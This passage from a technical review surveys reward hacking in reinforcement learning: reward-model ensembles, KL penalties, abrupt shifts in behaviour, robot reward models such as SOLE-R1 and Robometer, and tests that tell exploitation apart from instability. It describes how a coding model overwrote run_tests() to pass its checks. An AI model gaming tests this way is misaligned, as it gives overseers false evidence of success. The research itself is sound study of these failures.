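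Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern with openly available models and then made the labels more realistic by flipping 25% of them. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and it cost a lot of performance. With five reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss, provided they combined the models cautiously. One way was to use the lowest of the five rewards. The other was

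reward = mean of the five − λᵥ × variance of the five

where λᵥ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Simply averaging the five did not prevent overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, because one model that is far too generous can still pull up the mean. As with ensembles in control tasks, an error that all five share would get past the cautious versions too.

More recent results on KL penalties are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar levels of reward hacking, as measured by a gold-standard judge, for penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the weakest regularisation they tried. Their policies had probably not reached the peak gold rating in that test, in which case stronger regularisation only slowed useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports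 a case where training without a penalty reduced reward hacking. A strong penalty pulled the policy back towards the initial model's mix of good and bad answers, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training omits the KL penalty. It also explains that the penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do without correcting the reward.

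### Abrupt changes in control tasks

Gao's curves bend gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found some that don't. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand for four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies of increasing capability, mainly by enlarging the policy network, and measured both the proxy and the true reward.

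More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those the drop was abrupt and came with a visible change in behaviour. In a traffic task like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, policies with small networks merged their cars onto the highway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies learned to block the ramp only above a certain network size.

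The researchers also varied training time in Riverraid, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Yet their summary, based mainly on network size, lists what appears to be the same proxy as harmless. A proxy may therefore look safe as one kind of capability increases, such as network size, but fail as another increases, such as training time.

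An abrupt change makes extrapolation much less reliable. Suppose someone trains four small networks as traffic policies, and both proxy and true reward rise with network size. A line through those points would predict further improvement from a fifth, larger network. But the four policies all merge, so their results give no information about a policy that blocks the ramp. More measurements of the small networks would make the line more precise but would not improve the prediction.

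Most of these plots compare separately trained networks of different sizes. An abrupt drop in true return therefore means that a successful pilot with a small network is weak evidence about a large one, but it doesn't mean that the return would collapse between two checkpoints of one run.

### Why a rising true return can turn

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the gap geometrically. Like the proof by Skalse and colleagues about hackable rewards, their explanation is based on how often a policy takes each action in each state. Training shifts those frequencies in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. No frequency can fall below zero, so training eventually hits a boundary and must change direction, and the new direction may be worse for the true return.

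Suppose a robot divides its time between three activities with these rewards per minute:

| Activity | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 0.8 | 1 |
| Polishing one spot | 1 | 0 |
| Knocking things over | 0 | −1 |

The robot starts by dividing its time equally between tidying, polishing and knocking things over. Training first replaces knocking things over with more tidying and polishing. When the robot has stopped knocking things over, it spends 44% of its time tidying and 56% polishing. The learned return per minute has risen from 0.60 to 0.91 and the true return from 0 to 0.44. The robot can now gain more learned reward only by replacing tidying with polishing. As it does so, the learned return rises slightly to 1, and the true return drops back to 0.

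The true return rises in a straight line at first, with no sign that a turning point is coming. The turning point comes when the robot runs out of improvements that increase both rewards. The reward itself does not change at that point.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy makes the true return rise and then fall, using about 30,000 small simulated problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how they generated the problems and can't be applied to learned rewards in robotics, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often doesn't cause this pattern.

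### Curves that never rise and fall

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple example. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks all outputs correctly. The gap between the raw scores never closes, but best-of-n sampling can't cause a systematic decline in true reward however large n becomes. (In control tasks, the constant is harmless only if episode length is fixed, as the CartPole example showed.)

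Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns that can appear as selection by a proxy gets stricter:

- the true reward keeps rising
- it rises and then falls
- it falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking"
- it falls from the start

How the gap changes depends on how the true reward varies among outputs that the proxy ranks highly. Best-of-n sampling with a large n almost always returns an output from the top of the proxy's ranking. If the proxy is reliable except in its top 5%, moderate selection raises the true reward but strict selection lowers it. If even mild selection lowers the true reward, it is best not to use the proxy.

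Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n sampling and similar methods. This is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward then rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.07 with 30, and rises to 0.99 with 5,000. For best-of-n sampling, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises. That is plausible for many reward models but hard to check without the true reward.

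### Recent language-model and multimodal results

Several 2026 experiments use rules or automatic tests as proxies instead of learned rewards, but their curves are read in the same way. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. In one task, with questions about charts, the reward checked only the format of the answer. The reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold, so the run ended with a large gap even though accuracy did not decline overall. A much larger model also judged the answers against those from before reinforcement learning, and its ratings fell as the reward rose. Whether this run looks harmful or merely unproductive therefore depends on the ground-truth metric.

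In a second task, the model had to decide whether to answer a question or refuse it as unsafe, and the reward strongly favoured refusing. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the reward rose throughout training while the judge's rating of the answers kept falling. This is closer to the fourth of Khalaf's patterns than to Gao's curve, because the rating did not improve at first.

Larger models exploited this reward less. The judge classified 42.6% of responses as reward hacking at 2 billion parameters and 18.3% at 32 billion, although it still rated over half of the larger model's responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks usually did more harm. Both results can hold if larger networks are better at finding exploits but larger pretrained models also start out better at the real task. Which effect is stronger probably depends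 on how easy the exploit is to find. Even the smallest model could refuse every question, since that takes no skill.

Exploitation can also start suddenly in language models. In one LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B earned its reward when its code passed the function run_tests(), but a loophole allowed the model to replace that function with its own. The ground-truth metric was a full set of hidden tests that the model could not overwrite. Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of responses. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, exploits outnumbered correct solutions in every run, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of evaluation problems. Hacking still rose slowly in some runs that used ground-truth labels to filter out hacked samples.

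In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing of such changes in 325 coding runs. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

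When Deng and colleagues used five complete runs to predict the median onset in five more runs with the same settings, the average error was still 24%. A simulator that tracked how each response shifted later behaviour on every problem had an error of 11%. It was fitted to ten runs of a smaller model and made its predictions before the larger model's training began, using the larger model's initial responses and planned training settings. Onset is therefore partly predictable in advance, but not from the initial hacking rate alone.

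### What early stopping can and cannot do

A researcher who can measure the true return during training can apply early stopping by saving checkpoints and keeping the one with the highest true return. If the return falls smoothly after its peak, the timing need not be exact. In the illustrative reinforcement-learning case, the gold reward stays within about 10% of its peak from d = 6 to d = 15. But if the return drops abruptly, the researcher has to save checkpoints often enough to have one from just before the drop.

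Without the true return, it's much harder to know when to stop optimising. Khalaf and colleagues' method calculates the best number of samples for best-of-n sampling, but it needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. This is practical when the true score is available but takes a lot of compute, for instance when it comes from a larger reward model. The number of training steps from an earlier run is a poor guide to when to stop, as the variation in Deng's runs shows.

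Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that doesn't require the true return, only a limit θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards. The angle is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically, and it grows as they disagree more. The rule is to stop when

gain in learned return / change in visit frequencies < sin(θ) × size of the learned reward

The left side measures how much learned return the policy gains for each unit of change in its behaviour. In the tidying robot example, this is 0.75 on the first stretch and 0.14 on the second. The actual angle between the two rewards is 41 degrees, which gives a threshold of 0.49, so the rule stops training exactly at the turn. Someone who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would get a threshold of 0.13 and continue until the true return was back at 0.

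With a correct limit, the rule prevented every decline in true reward in the experiments. But it has to stop optimisation as soon as any true reward within the limit might fall, so it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs the policy's visit frequencies, which take a lot of computation to estimate for a humanoid with continuous movements.

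Stopping early also can't improve the learned reward function. In the illustrative case, stopping at the best point gives a gold reward of 3.1, and a higher one requires a larger reward model, more data or new labels. If the true return falls from the start, the best checkpoint is the initial policy. If it falls and later recovers, a rule that stops at the first decline will miss the recovery. If an exploit raises the learned return while the true return stays flat, as nearly happened with accuracy in the chart task, there is no peak to stop at.

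## How can reward hacking be told apart from instability and a weak reward?

Stopping early helps only if the policy has begun to exploit the reward. The true return can also fall because the learning algorithm is unstable, or stay low because the learned reward never guided the policy towards the task. These problems need different fixes. New labels may close a loophole in the learned reward, but they won't help an agent whose learning rate is too high.

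For each of six patterns that the two curves can form, the table lists the possible causes and the first test to run. It applies when the ground-truth metric is sound.

| Learned return | True return | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | A useful reward; a reward that pays for any long episode; an exploit alongside real progress | Train on a constant reward, and look for specific failures in videos |
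| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking; unstable training while the reward's scale drifts upwards | Rescore saved episodes with one fixed reward model, then watch the highest-scoring ones |
| Rises | Stays flat | An exploit that stops short of the goal; progress that the metric doesn't register; a metric already at its maximum | Use a finer metric, such as distance to the goal, and watch videos |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | A weak reward; an agent that can't learn the task; a discriminator that the agent never fools | Train the same agent on the true reward |
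| Swings or collapses | Swings or collapses | An unstable learning algorithm; a reward that keeps changing | Train on the true reward and on a frozen learned reward, with several seeds each |
| Stays flat or falls | Rises | A discriminator that improves along with the policy; renormalisation; a reward that misses successes | Rescore saved episodes with one fixed reward model |

When the learned reward and the ground-truth metric both rise, the learned reward may have contributed little to the improvement. As in CartPole, a reward that is always positive, such as the adversarial −ln(1 − D), favours long episodes whatever the discriminator has learned. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that even constant rewards can outperform the usual adversarial ones in some environments. An agent trained on a constant reward is therefore an easy comparison for any task that ends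 when the robot falls. Real progress can also hide exploitation. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues found that robots opened the wrong drawer more often even as their success rate rose.

When the learned return rises but the true return stays flat, progress can be mistaken for reward hacking. In MountainCar with discrete actions, nearly every failed episode returns −200, however close the car gets to the goal. Plotting the car's highest position would show whether the learned reward is helping.

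### Perceived and true success on 40 robot tasks

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by plotting each task's true success against its perceived success. Perceived success is the highest progress score the reward model gives during an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is calculated in the same way from the environment's own reward. They class a failure as reward hacking if perceived success is high and true success is low. If both are low, they call the failure signal-limited, meaning that the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from.

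The 40 tasks included opening drawers, pressing buttons and picking up cans, in four simulation suites and on a real robot arm. Each policy started with random actions and trained only on progress scores that a reward model computed from video. SOLE-R1, the team's own reward model, is a fine-tuned vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. For each frame, it generates reasoning about what has changed, then a score from −100 to 100. The team compared it with several specialised robot reward models and with GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, among the strongest general-purpose models at the time.

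Policies trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Most failures with GPT-5 and both Gemini models were reward hacking, in which the policies reliably earned high progress scores while true success stayed near zero. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were instead signal-limited.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 recorded episodes by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. With GPT-5, 42% of failures came from scores that indicated success when the images showed otherwise, for instance when the gripper blocked the view of an object and the model scored it as lifted. This share was 38% for Gemini-3-Pro and 9% for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as first contact or the release of a latch.

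The recordings matter because perceived success uses each episode's maximum score, which random errors can inflate. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores a random 5% of frames as complete, whatever the robot does. A 20-frame episode would then contain at least one false completion 64% of the time, so a policy that moves at random would have a perceived success of at least 64%. This would count as reward hacking on the plot, although the policy had learned nothing. Scoring the untrained policy the same way would reveal the problem, because exploitation should raise perceived success above that starting level.

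The signal-limited label is also uncertain. If both kinds of success are low, the reward may be weak, or it may be good but the agent never found the right behaviour. For tasks that SOLE-R1 solved and GPT-5 did not, the agent was evidently capable, so GPT-5's rewards probably caused the failure. For the 16 tasks on which SOLE-R1 fell short of 50%, the same reasoning applies only if another reward model did better.

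Schroeder and colleagues support their interpretation by noting that predicted and true rewards were also poorly correlated in many signal-limited failures. But when a robot hovers near a handle for the whole episode, the true reward barely varies, so any reward model's scores would correlate poorly with it. The low correlation may therefore result from the failure. Scoring recordings of successful episodes of the same task would test the reward more fairly.

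### How training videos changed the type of failure

The strongest evidence that these failures came from the reward model comes from an experiment that changed its training data. SOLE-R1 learned from videos of failure as well as success. In simulation, the researchers inserted random actions into expert demonstrations, which produced episodes where the robot missed the object, touched it without gripping it firmly or dropped it on the way. They couldn't do this with existing videos of real robots, so they reversed parts of those videos to make the robot appear to undo its progress.

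They then retrained the reward model without the simulated failures, kept the reversed videos and ran the tasks again. A substantially larger share of the failures were now reward hacking. Policies got credit for progress by hovering near an object or lining up with it. Since the learning algorithm and its settings were the same, the shift must have come from the reward model.

A likely reason is that a reversed expert video contains only positions the expert passed through, so it never shows a gripper closed just beside the handle. A reward model trained without such near misses may score them as progress, and a policy that is still learning produces many of them.

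Removing the model's general training on spatial and multi-frame reasoning also led to more reward hacking. Removing the written reasoning instead made more failures signal-limited. Progress scores stayed level for long stretches and barely changed when the gripper closed on an object. Both changes reduced success, so the success rate alone would not have shown that the first made the reward easier to exploit and the second made it harder to learn from.

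### Four causes of a low score

Ibarz and colleagues identified four possible causes of low game scores: a reward model that fits its labels badly, an agent that fails to maximise the learned reward, wrong labels, and a labeller whose goal differs from the game's.

To check the reward model's fit, they compared its loss with the lowest loss that any model could achieve. When a labeller declares a tie, the cross-entropy for that pair can't go below ln 2, or 0.69. If 80% of pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.55, so a loss of 0.60 would be close to perfect. With no ties, the same loss would be only slightly better than guessing.

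By this standard, the reward models for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fitted their labels fairly well, while the losses in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest were 50% to 100% above the minimum. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times the minimum, but the agent still played well. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so many pairs of clips differ by a single point. The reward model missed those small differences but captured crashes, which matter much more.

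The reward model fit well in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, yet these were two of the three games in which new agents exploited a frozen reward model. The loss measures errors only on labelled clips, and exploits usually involve behaviour that those clips don't cover.

Training the same kind of agent on the true reward helps check whether the agent itself caused a poor result. In Breakout, agents averaged 85 points with the learned reward and 310 with the true one, so the algorithm could score much higher. Part of the gap may be luck, because the score depends heavily on whether an agent discovers how to send the ball behind the wall. In Pong, the agent did better with the learned reward (19 points) than with the true one (11), so the true-reward score is a useful reference but not an upper limit.

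This comparison shows that the agent can maximise the true reward, but not whether it maximised the learned one. A more direct test is to score both policies with the learned reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, the other policy failed to maximise the learned reward it was trained on. If the policy trained on the true reward scores lower but does the task better, the learned reward is at fault. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reported the second result.

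The runs with a synthetic labeller that erred at a set rate help separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of a labeller having a different goal. Error rates like those of the human labellers had little effect in most games but hurt performance considerably in Montezuma's Revenge. Wrong labels can therefore explain part of the poor result with human labels in that game, and the labeller's dislike of deaths probably explains some of the rest. The human labellers also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent headed in promising directions. This instead created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour.

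The list of four omits a case. A reward model can fit correct labels from a labeller with the right goal, and an agent can maximise its reward, yet the score may still be low because the reward is wrong on behaviour nobody labelled. Ibarz and colleagues covered this case separately with their frozen reward models.

Ordinary software faults can look like any of these causes. In the same project, the score was hidden slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames, which reduced scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Training on the true reward with the same frames should also fail, which would show that the learned reward wasn't the cause.

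### When a discriminator supplies the reward

In adversarial imitation, the learned return can fall while the policy improves, because the discriminator keeps learning too. Suppose a weak discriminator outputs D = 0.6 for the agent's first clumsy movements, a better one outputs 0.2 for slightly improved movements, and the final one outputs 0.5 for the finished policy, the value for perfect imitation. With the reward −ln(1 − D), the learned return over 1,000 steps falls from 916 to 223 and then rises to 693, although the policy improved throughout.

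Even the sign of the final learned reward depends on the implementation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which introduced GAIL, uses log D as a cost, with D high for the agent's behaviour, so a perfect imitator earns 0.69 per step. If log D is instead the reward and D is high for the expert's behaviour, a perfect imitator earns −0.69 per step.

A plateau near 0.69 doesn't prove success, because a discriminator that has learned nothing also outputs 1/2. A successful run is also unlikely to settle there exactly. *C-GAIL* (2024) proves that standard GAIL training does not converge to the state where the policy equals the expert and D is 1/2. This is because the entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably, keeps pushing the policy away from the expert. Without the bonus, that state is an equilibrium, but that alone doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

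A discriminator can also be too accurate to provide a useful reward. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes high discriminator accuracy as the first sign of unstable training. If the discriminator confidently rejects everything the agent does, all behaviour earns about the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which changes are improvements. The learned reward and the ground-truth metric then both stay flat. Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs helped, because it made the agent's behaviour harder to distinguish from the demonstrations.

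In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) studied these problems in simulated humanoids that learned to walk from motion-capture recordings. They used adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method similar to GAIL. In one experiment, they trained the policy for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then continued training only the discriminator. The rewards still varied widely, even though the policy no longer changed. They varied less when the policy had trained for longer, probably because its movements had become more like the expert's.

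In another experiment, they paused the policy's training and retrained the discriminator to tell the policy's movements from the expert's. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, even for a policy trained on 5 million samples, and its scores for the policy's movements dropped to zero. An output near 1/2 during normal training may therefore mean only that the discriminator hasn't trained enough on the current policy's movements.

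Diwan and colleagues' own method, NEAR, avoids using a discriminator that changes during training. It trains a network on the expert's movements before reinforcement learning starts and uses the network's output as the reward. But it switches between 50 versions of that reward as the policy improves, and the learned return often drops at a switch. The researchers attribute these drops to movements for which the new version is poorly defined.

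Part of the drop in return may also come from a change in the reward's scale. Each version of the reward divides the same network output by a noise level σ, and each σ is about 14% smaller than the last, so a switch multiplies every raw reward by about 1.17. If the raw rewards are negative, the return drops at once even though the robot moves as before. Scoring the same stored episodes with the versions before and after the switch would show how much of the drop comes from the change of reward.

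An unstable reward did not necessarily lead to a worse policy. AMP matched NEAR's average pose error in walking and had a lower error in four of the other five movements. Its final results also varied less between runs in five of the six movements. In the slow "mummy walk", for example, the error was 0.41 ± 0.01 metres for AMP and 0.66 ± 0.39 for NEAR. These errors came from the 20 highest-reward episodes out of thousands, so they only show how each policy performed when its own reward was highest. Still, they are a reason not to reject a policy just because its discriminator reward fluctuates.

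### Measuring the cost of a changing reward

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an undertrained discriminator slows learning. In their main test, a policy moves a small window over a cluttered image and a discriminator tries to recognise the digit in it. The policy's reward depends on the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct digit. At first, the discriminator is inaccurate and gives noisy rewards, so the policy learns slowly. The policy therefore collects uninformative views, which slow the discriminator's learning.

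They replaced the changing discriminator with a fixed one from a finished run and trained the policy again. It learned faster and reached a higher accuracy, which shows that noise in the changing reward had been holding it back. (They call this set-up "reward hacking" because they swapped the reward's source. It has nothing to do with exploiting a reward.)

Errors in the discriminator's probability affect the reward most when the probability is small, because the reward is usually the logarithm of that probability. Suppose an ideal discriminator would give the correct digit a probability of 0.1, and the real one is equally likely to give 0.05 or 0.15. The logarithmic reward is then either 0.69 too low or 0.41 too high, an average error of −0.14. At a true probability of 0.9, errors of the same size change the reward by less than 0.06. The noise is therefore worst early in training, when the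 probabilities are low and the policy most needs guidance.

Li and colleagues proposed a reward that is linear in the probability and never negative:

reward = max(q − p, 0)

Here q is the discriminator's probability for the correct label and p is the label's frequency, which is 0.1 for ten equally common digits. Before clipping, errors of +0.05 and −0.05 in q now cancel on average. The linear, logarithmic and accuracy-based rewards performed similarly with the fixed discriminator, but the linear reward lost much less performance than the other two with the changing one. Its advantage therefore came from reducing noise rather than from defining a better goal. The tests used three seeds. Their rewards were based on classification, so the results may not apply to rewards fitted to preferences.

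### What each test rules out

Rescoring old episodes and watching videos are sensible first checks because they require no new training. Suppose a humanoid's true return falls from 6,000 to 1,500 while its logged learned return falls from 700 to 400. The logged return could have fallen because the policy collapsed or because the learned reward changed during training. If a fixed reward model gives the early episodes 500 and the late ones 650, the policy has been gaining learned reward and the logged fall came from changes in the reward, so a plain collapse is unlikely. If the fixed model's scores fall too, the policy has become worse by both measures, and instability is a better explanation than exploitation.

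With adversarial rewards, the choice of fixed model matters. Diwan and colleagues point out that a discriminator learns to separate the expert from the current policy, and that its output on anything else can be arbitrary. The final discriminator may therefore misjudge early episodes. A new discriminator trained on episodes from all the checkpoints should be more reliable, and comparing several such discriminators would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

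Videos are most useful when the researcher picks the episodes with the highest learned return and marks when most of the reward arrives. Repeated behaviour that earns reward without advancing the task is direct evidence of an exploit. Aimless, varied movement suggests unstable training or a weak reward. The recording should include a camera angle that the reward model doesn't use, because if the object is hidden in the model's view, a human reviewer watching that view may misjudge the episode too.

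Training the same agent on the true reward tests whether the algorithm can learn the task. Gumbsch and colleagues did this on four Meta-World tasks with ten seeds. Success peaked at around 60% to 80% and then declined slightly, probably because the algorithm is unstable when rewards are rare. A similar peak and decline with a learned reward would therefore not be evidence of reward hacking. But if the agent succeeds with the true reward and never succeeds with the learned one, the algorithm and the task alone can't explain the failure.

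If the agent trained on the true reward also fails, the result is harder to interpret, because a reward given only on success provides no guidance to an agent that never succeeds. In one long, cluttered task, Schroeder and colleagues found that training with such a reward failed entirely, while training with SOLE-R1's progress scores raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 2% to a median of 12%. A second control with a true reward for partial progress would help show whether the task is too hard or the reward too rare.

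A reward can also miss successes, which can make the learned curve look too low. On Gumbsch and colleagues' demonstration clips of a robot moving a can, their improved prompt accepted no unfinished clips but recognised only 68.8% of the successful ones. At that rate, a policy that always succeeded would have a learned success rate of about 69%. Rescoring wouldn't fix this, but comparing the reward with the true outcome in each episode would reveal the missed successes.

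Repeating a run with different seeds shows whether a result is typical. If an exploit appears in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that three runs will all miss it and a 3% chance that ten will. The number of runs also limits how low a p-value a comparison can produce. Luo and colleagues compared five runs on a learned reward with five on the simulator's signal that the task was complete. In a test that shuffles runs between the groups, the difference in wrong-drawer failures had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest two-sided value possible with five runs per group. With three per group, the lowest possible value is 0.1, however large the difference.

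Differences between seeds aren't enough to identify the cause, since both exploitation and instability may affect only some runs. Telling them apart requires comparing the learned and ground-truth returns within each run. A bad run with an unusually high learned return suggests an exploit, while one where both returns are low suggests instability or a weak reward.

Training a new policy on a frozen reward keeps the reward from changing during training, and experiments have had opposite results. The changing reward had caused the problem in Li and colleagues' test, but it had been preventing exploitation in three of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games. If the new policy fails and its learned return also stays low, the frozen reward probably gives too little guidance to a policy learning from scratch, as McKinney and colleagues suspected in HalfCheetah. If training on a frozen reward is just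 as erratic as before, changes in the reward can't be the main cause, and the learning algorithm is the most likely one.

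## Can a policy exploit the reward while its success rate rises?

A success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so it can rise while one kind becomes more common. In the *CriticHack* experiments of October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After training, the arm succeeded more often, but it also more often opened the upper drawer instead.

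### Training on Robometer and on the true reward

The learned reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings of robots and people to estimate progress, detect success and pick the better of two videos. For the drawer task, the frozen model received eight frames from each episode and the instruction "open the middle drawer". Its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward for the whole episode.

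The initial policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, without any learned reward. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and turns it, over several steps, into a short sequence of movements. An episode succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer, which started partly open, opened more than 20 mm further. Both outcomes were determined from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, so Robometer's errors couldn't affect the measurement.

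As a control, the researchers trained policies on the true reward. This reward, called completion, is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. Each run lasted 5,040 episodes, and the researchers tested every final policy on the same 512 episodes. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of them and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the average changes in percentage points. Its last column includes successful episodes in which the robot also opened the upper drawer.

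| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened in any episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Completion (true reward) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs each with Robometer and completion gave similar results. Across all eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from episodes where the robot opened both drawers. The success rate didn't show this either, because it counted those episodes as ordinary successes.

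RoboReward-8B is a separate reward model that rates an episode's progress from 1 to 5. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained it partly on successful videos paired with instructions the robot had not carried out, which should have taught it to check the instruction. Robometer's training also included videos paired with the wrong instruction and labeled as zero progress. Neither model learned to tell the drawers apart reliably.

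Liang and colleagues had already noticed the problem in RoboReward, which often gave its top score when a robot picked up the wrong object. In their test on a real arm, training with a smaller version of RoboReward raised success from 20% to 55%, and Robometer raised it to 85%. The drawer results show that Robometer has a similar weakness.

Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning gives a reward at each step of −1 plus the predicted progress, and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed it earlier, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for successes. Because the reward was negative on most steps, opening the wrong drawer usually produced a higher return than opening the right one.

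If we treat the success rate as the true return, the initial and final Robometer policies don't meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the learned and true returns both rose. But part of the learned return came from behaviour that didn't help with the task, and the runs trained on the true reward show that the robot could learn the task without that behaviour.

### The same policies on a physical robot

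Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real Franka arm and cabinet, without further training. They tested three Robometer policies and three completion policies 40 times each, and the initial policy 120 times.

| Policy | Trials | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

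The Robometer policies failed by opening the wrong drawer more often than they succeeded. The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not. The Robometer policies succeeded only 6.7 points more often than the initial policy, which could be due to chance. The real trials are therefore good evidence that the tendency to open the wrong drawer carries over from simulation, but weaker evidence that the success rate also rose.

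### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common test of a reward model is whether it scores successes higher than failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical tests, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen person with a disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

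On the initial policy's 512 episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks respectable. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognise. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures well (AUROC 0.914) but separated them from wrong-object failures little better than chance (0.539). Even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

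*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon et al., 2019) describes the same problem in medicine, where good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small but important group of cases. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because training can make such cases more common.

To find out what Robometer was responding to, the researchers rescored recorded episodes with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02, so the model distinguished opening a drawer from an unrelated task. But with "open the top drawer", episodes where the robot opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those where it opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrustRoboReward* that progress scores alone can't show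 whether a reward model has understood a scene, and they add questions about the video to the model's training.

Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller errors on held-out episodes led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. The drawer results are consistent with this, because Lee and colleagues measured the policies by their success rates. A more accurate reward model may well produce more successes, but average accuracy is little help in predicting which failures will become more common.

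### Why both outcomes became more common

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, written λ earlier, so a small β means strong optimisation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best policy for this objective in the case of language models. For a robot, it assigns each possible trajectory τ the probability

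π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

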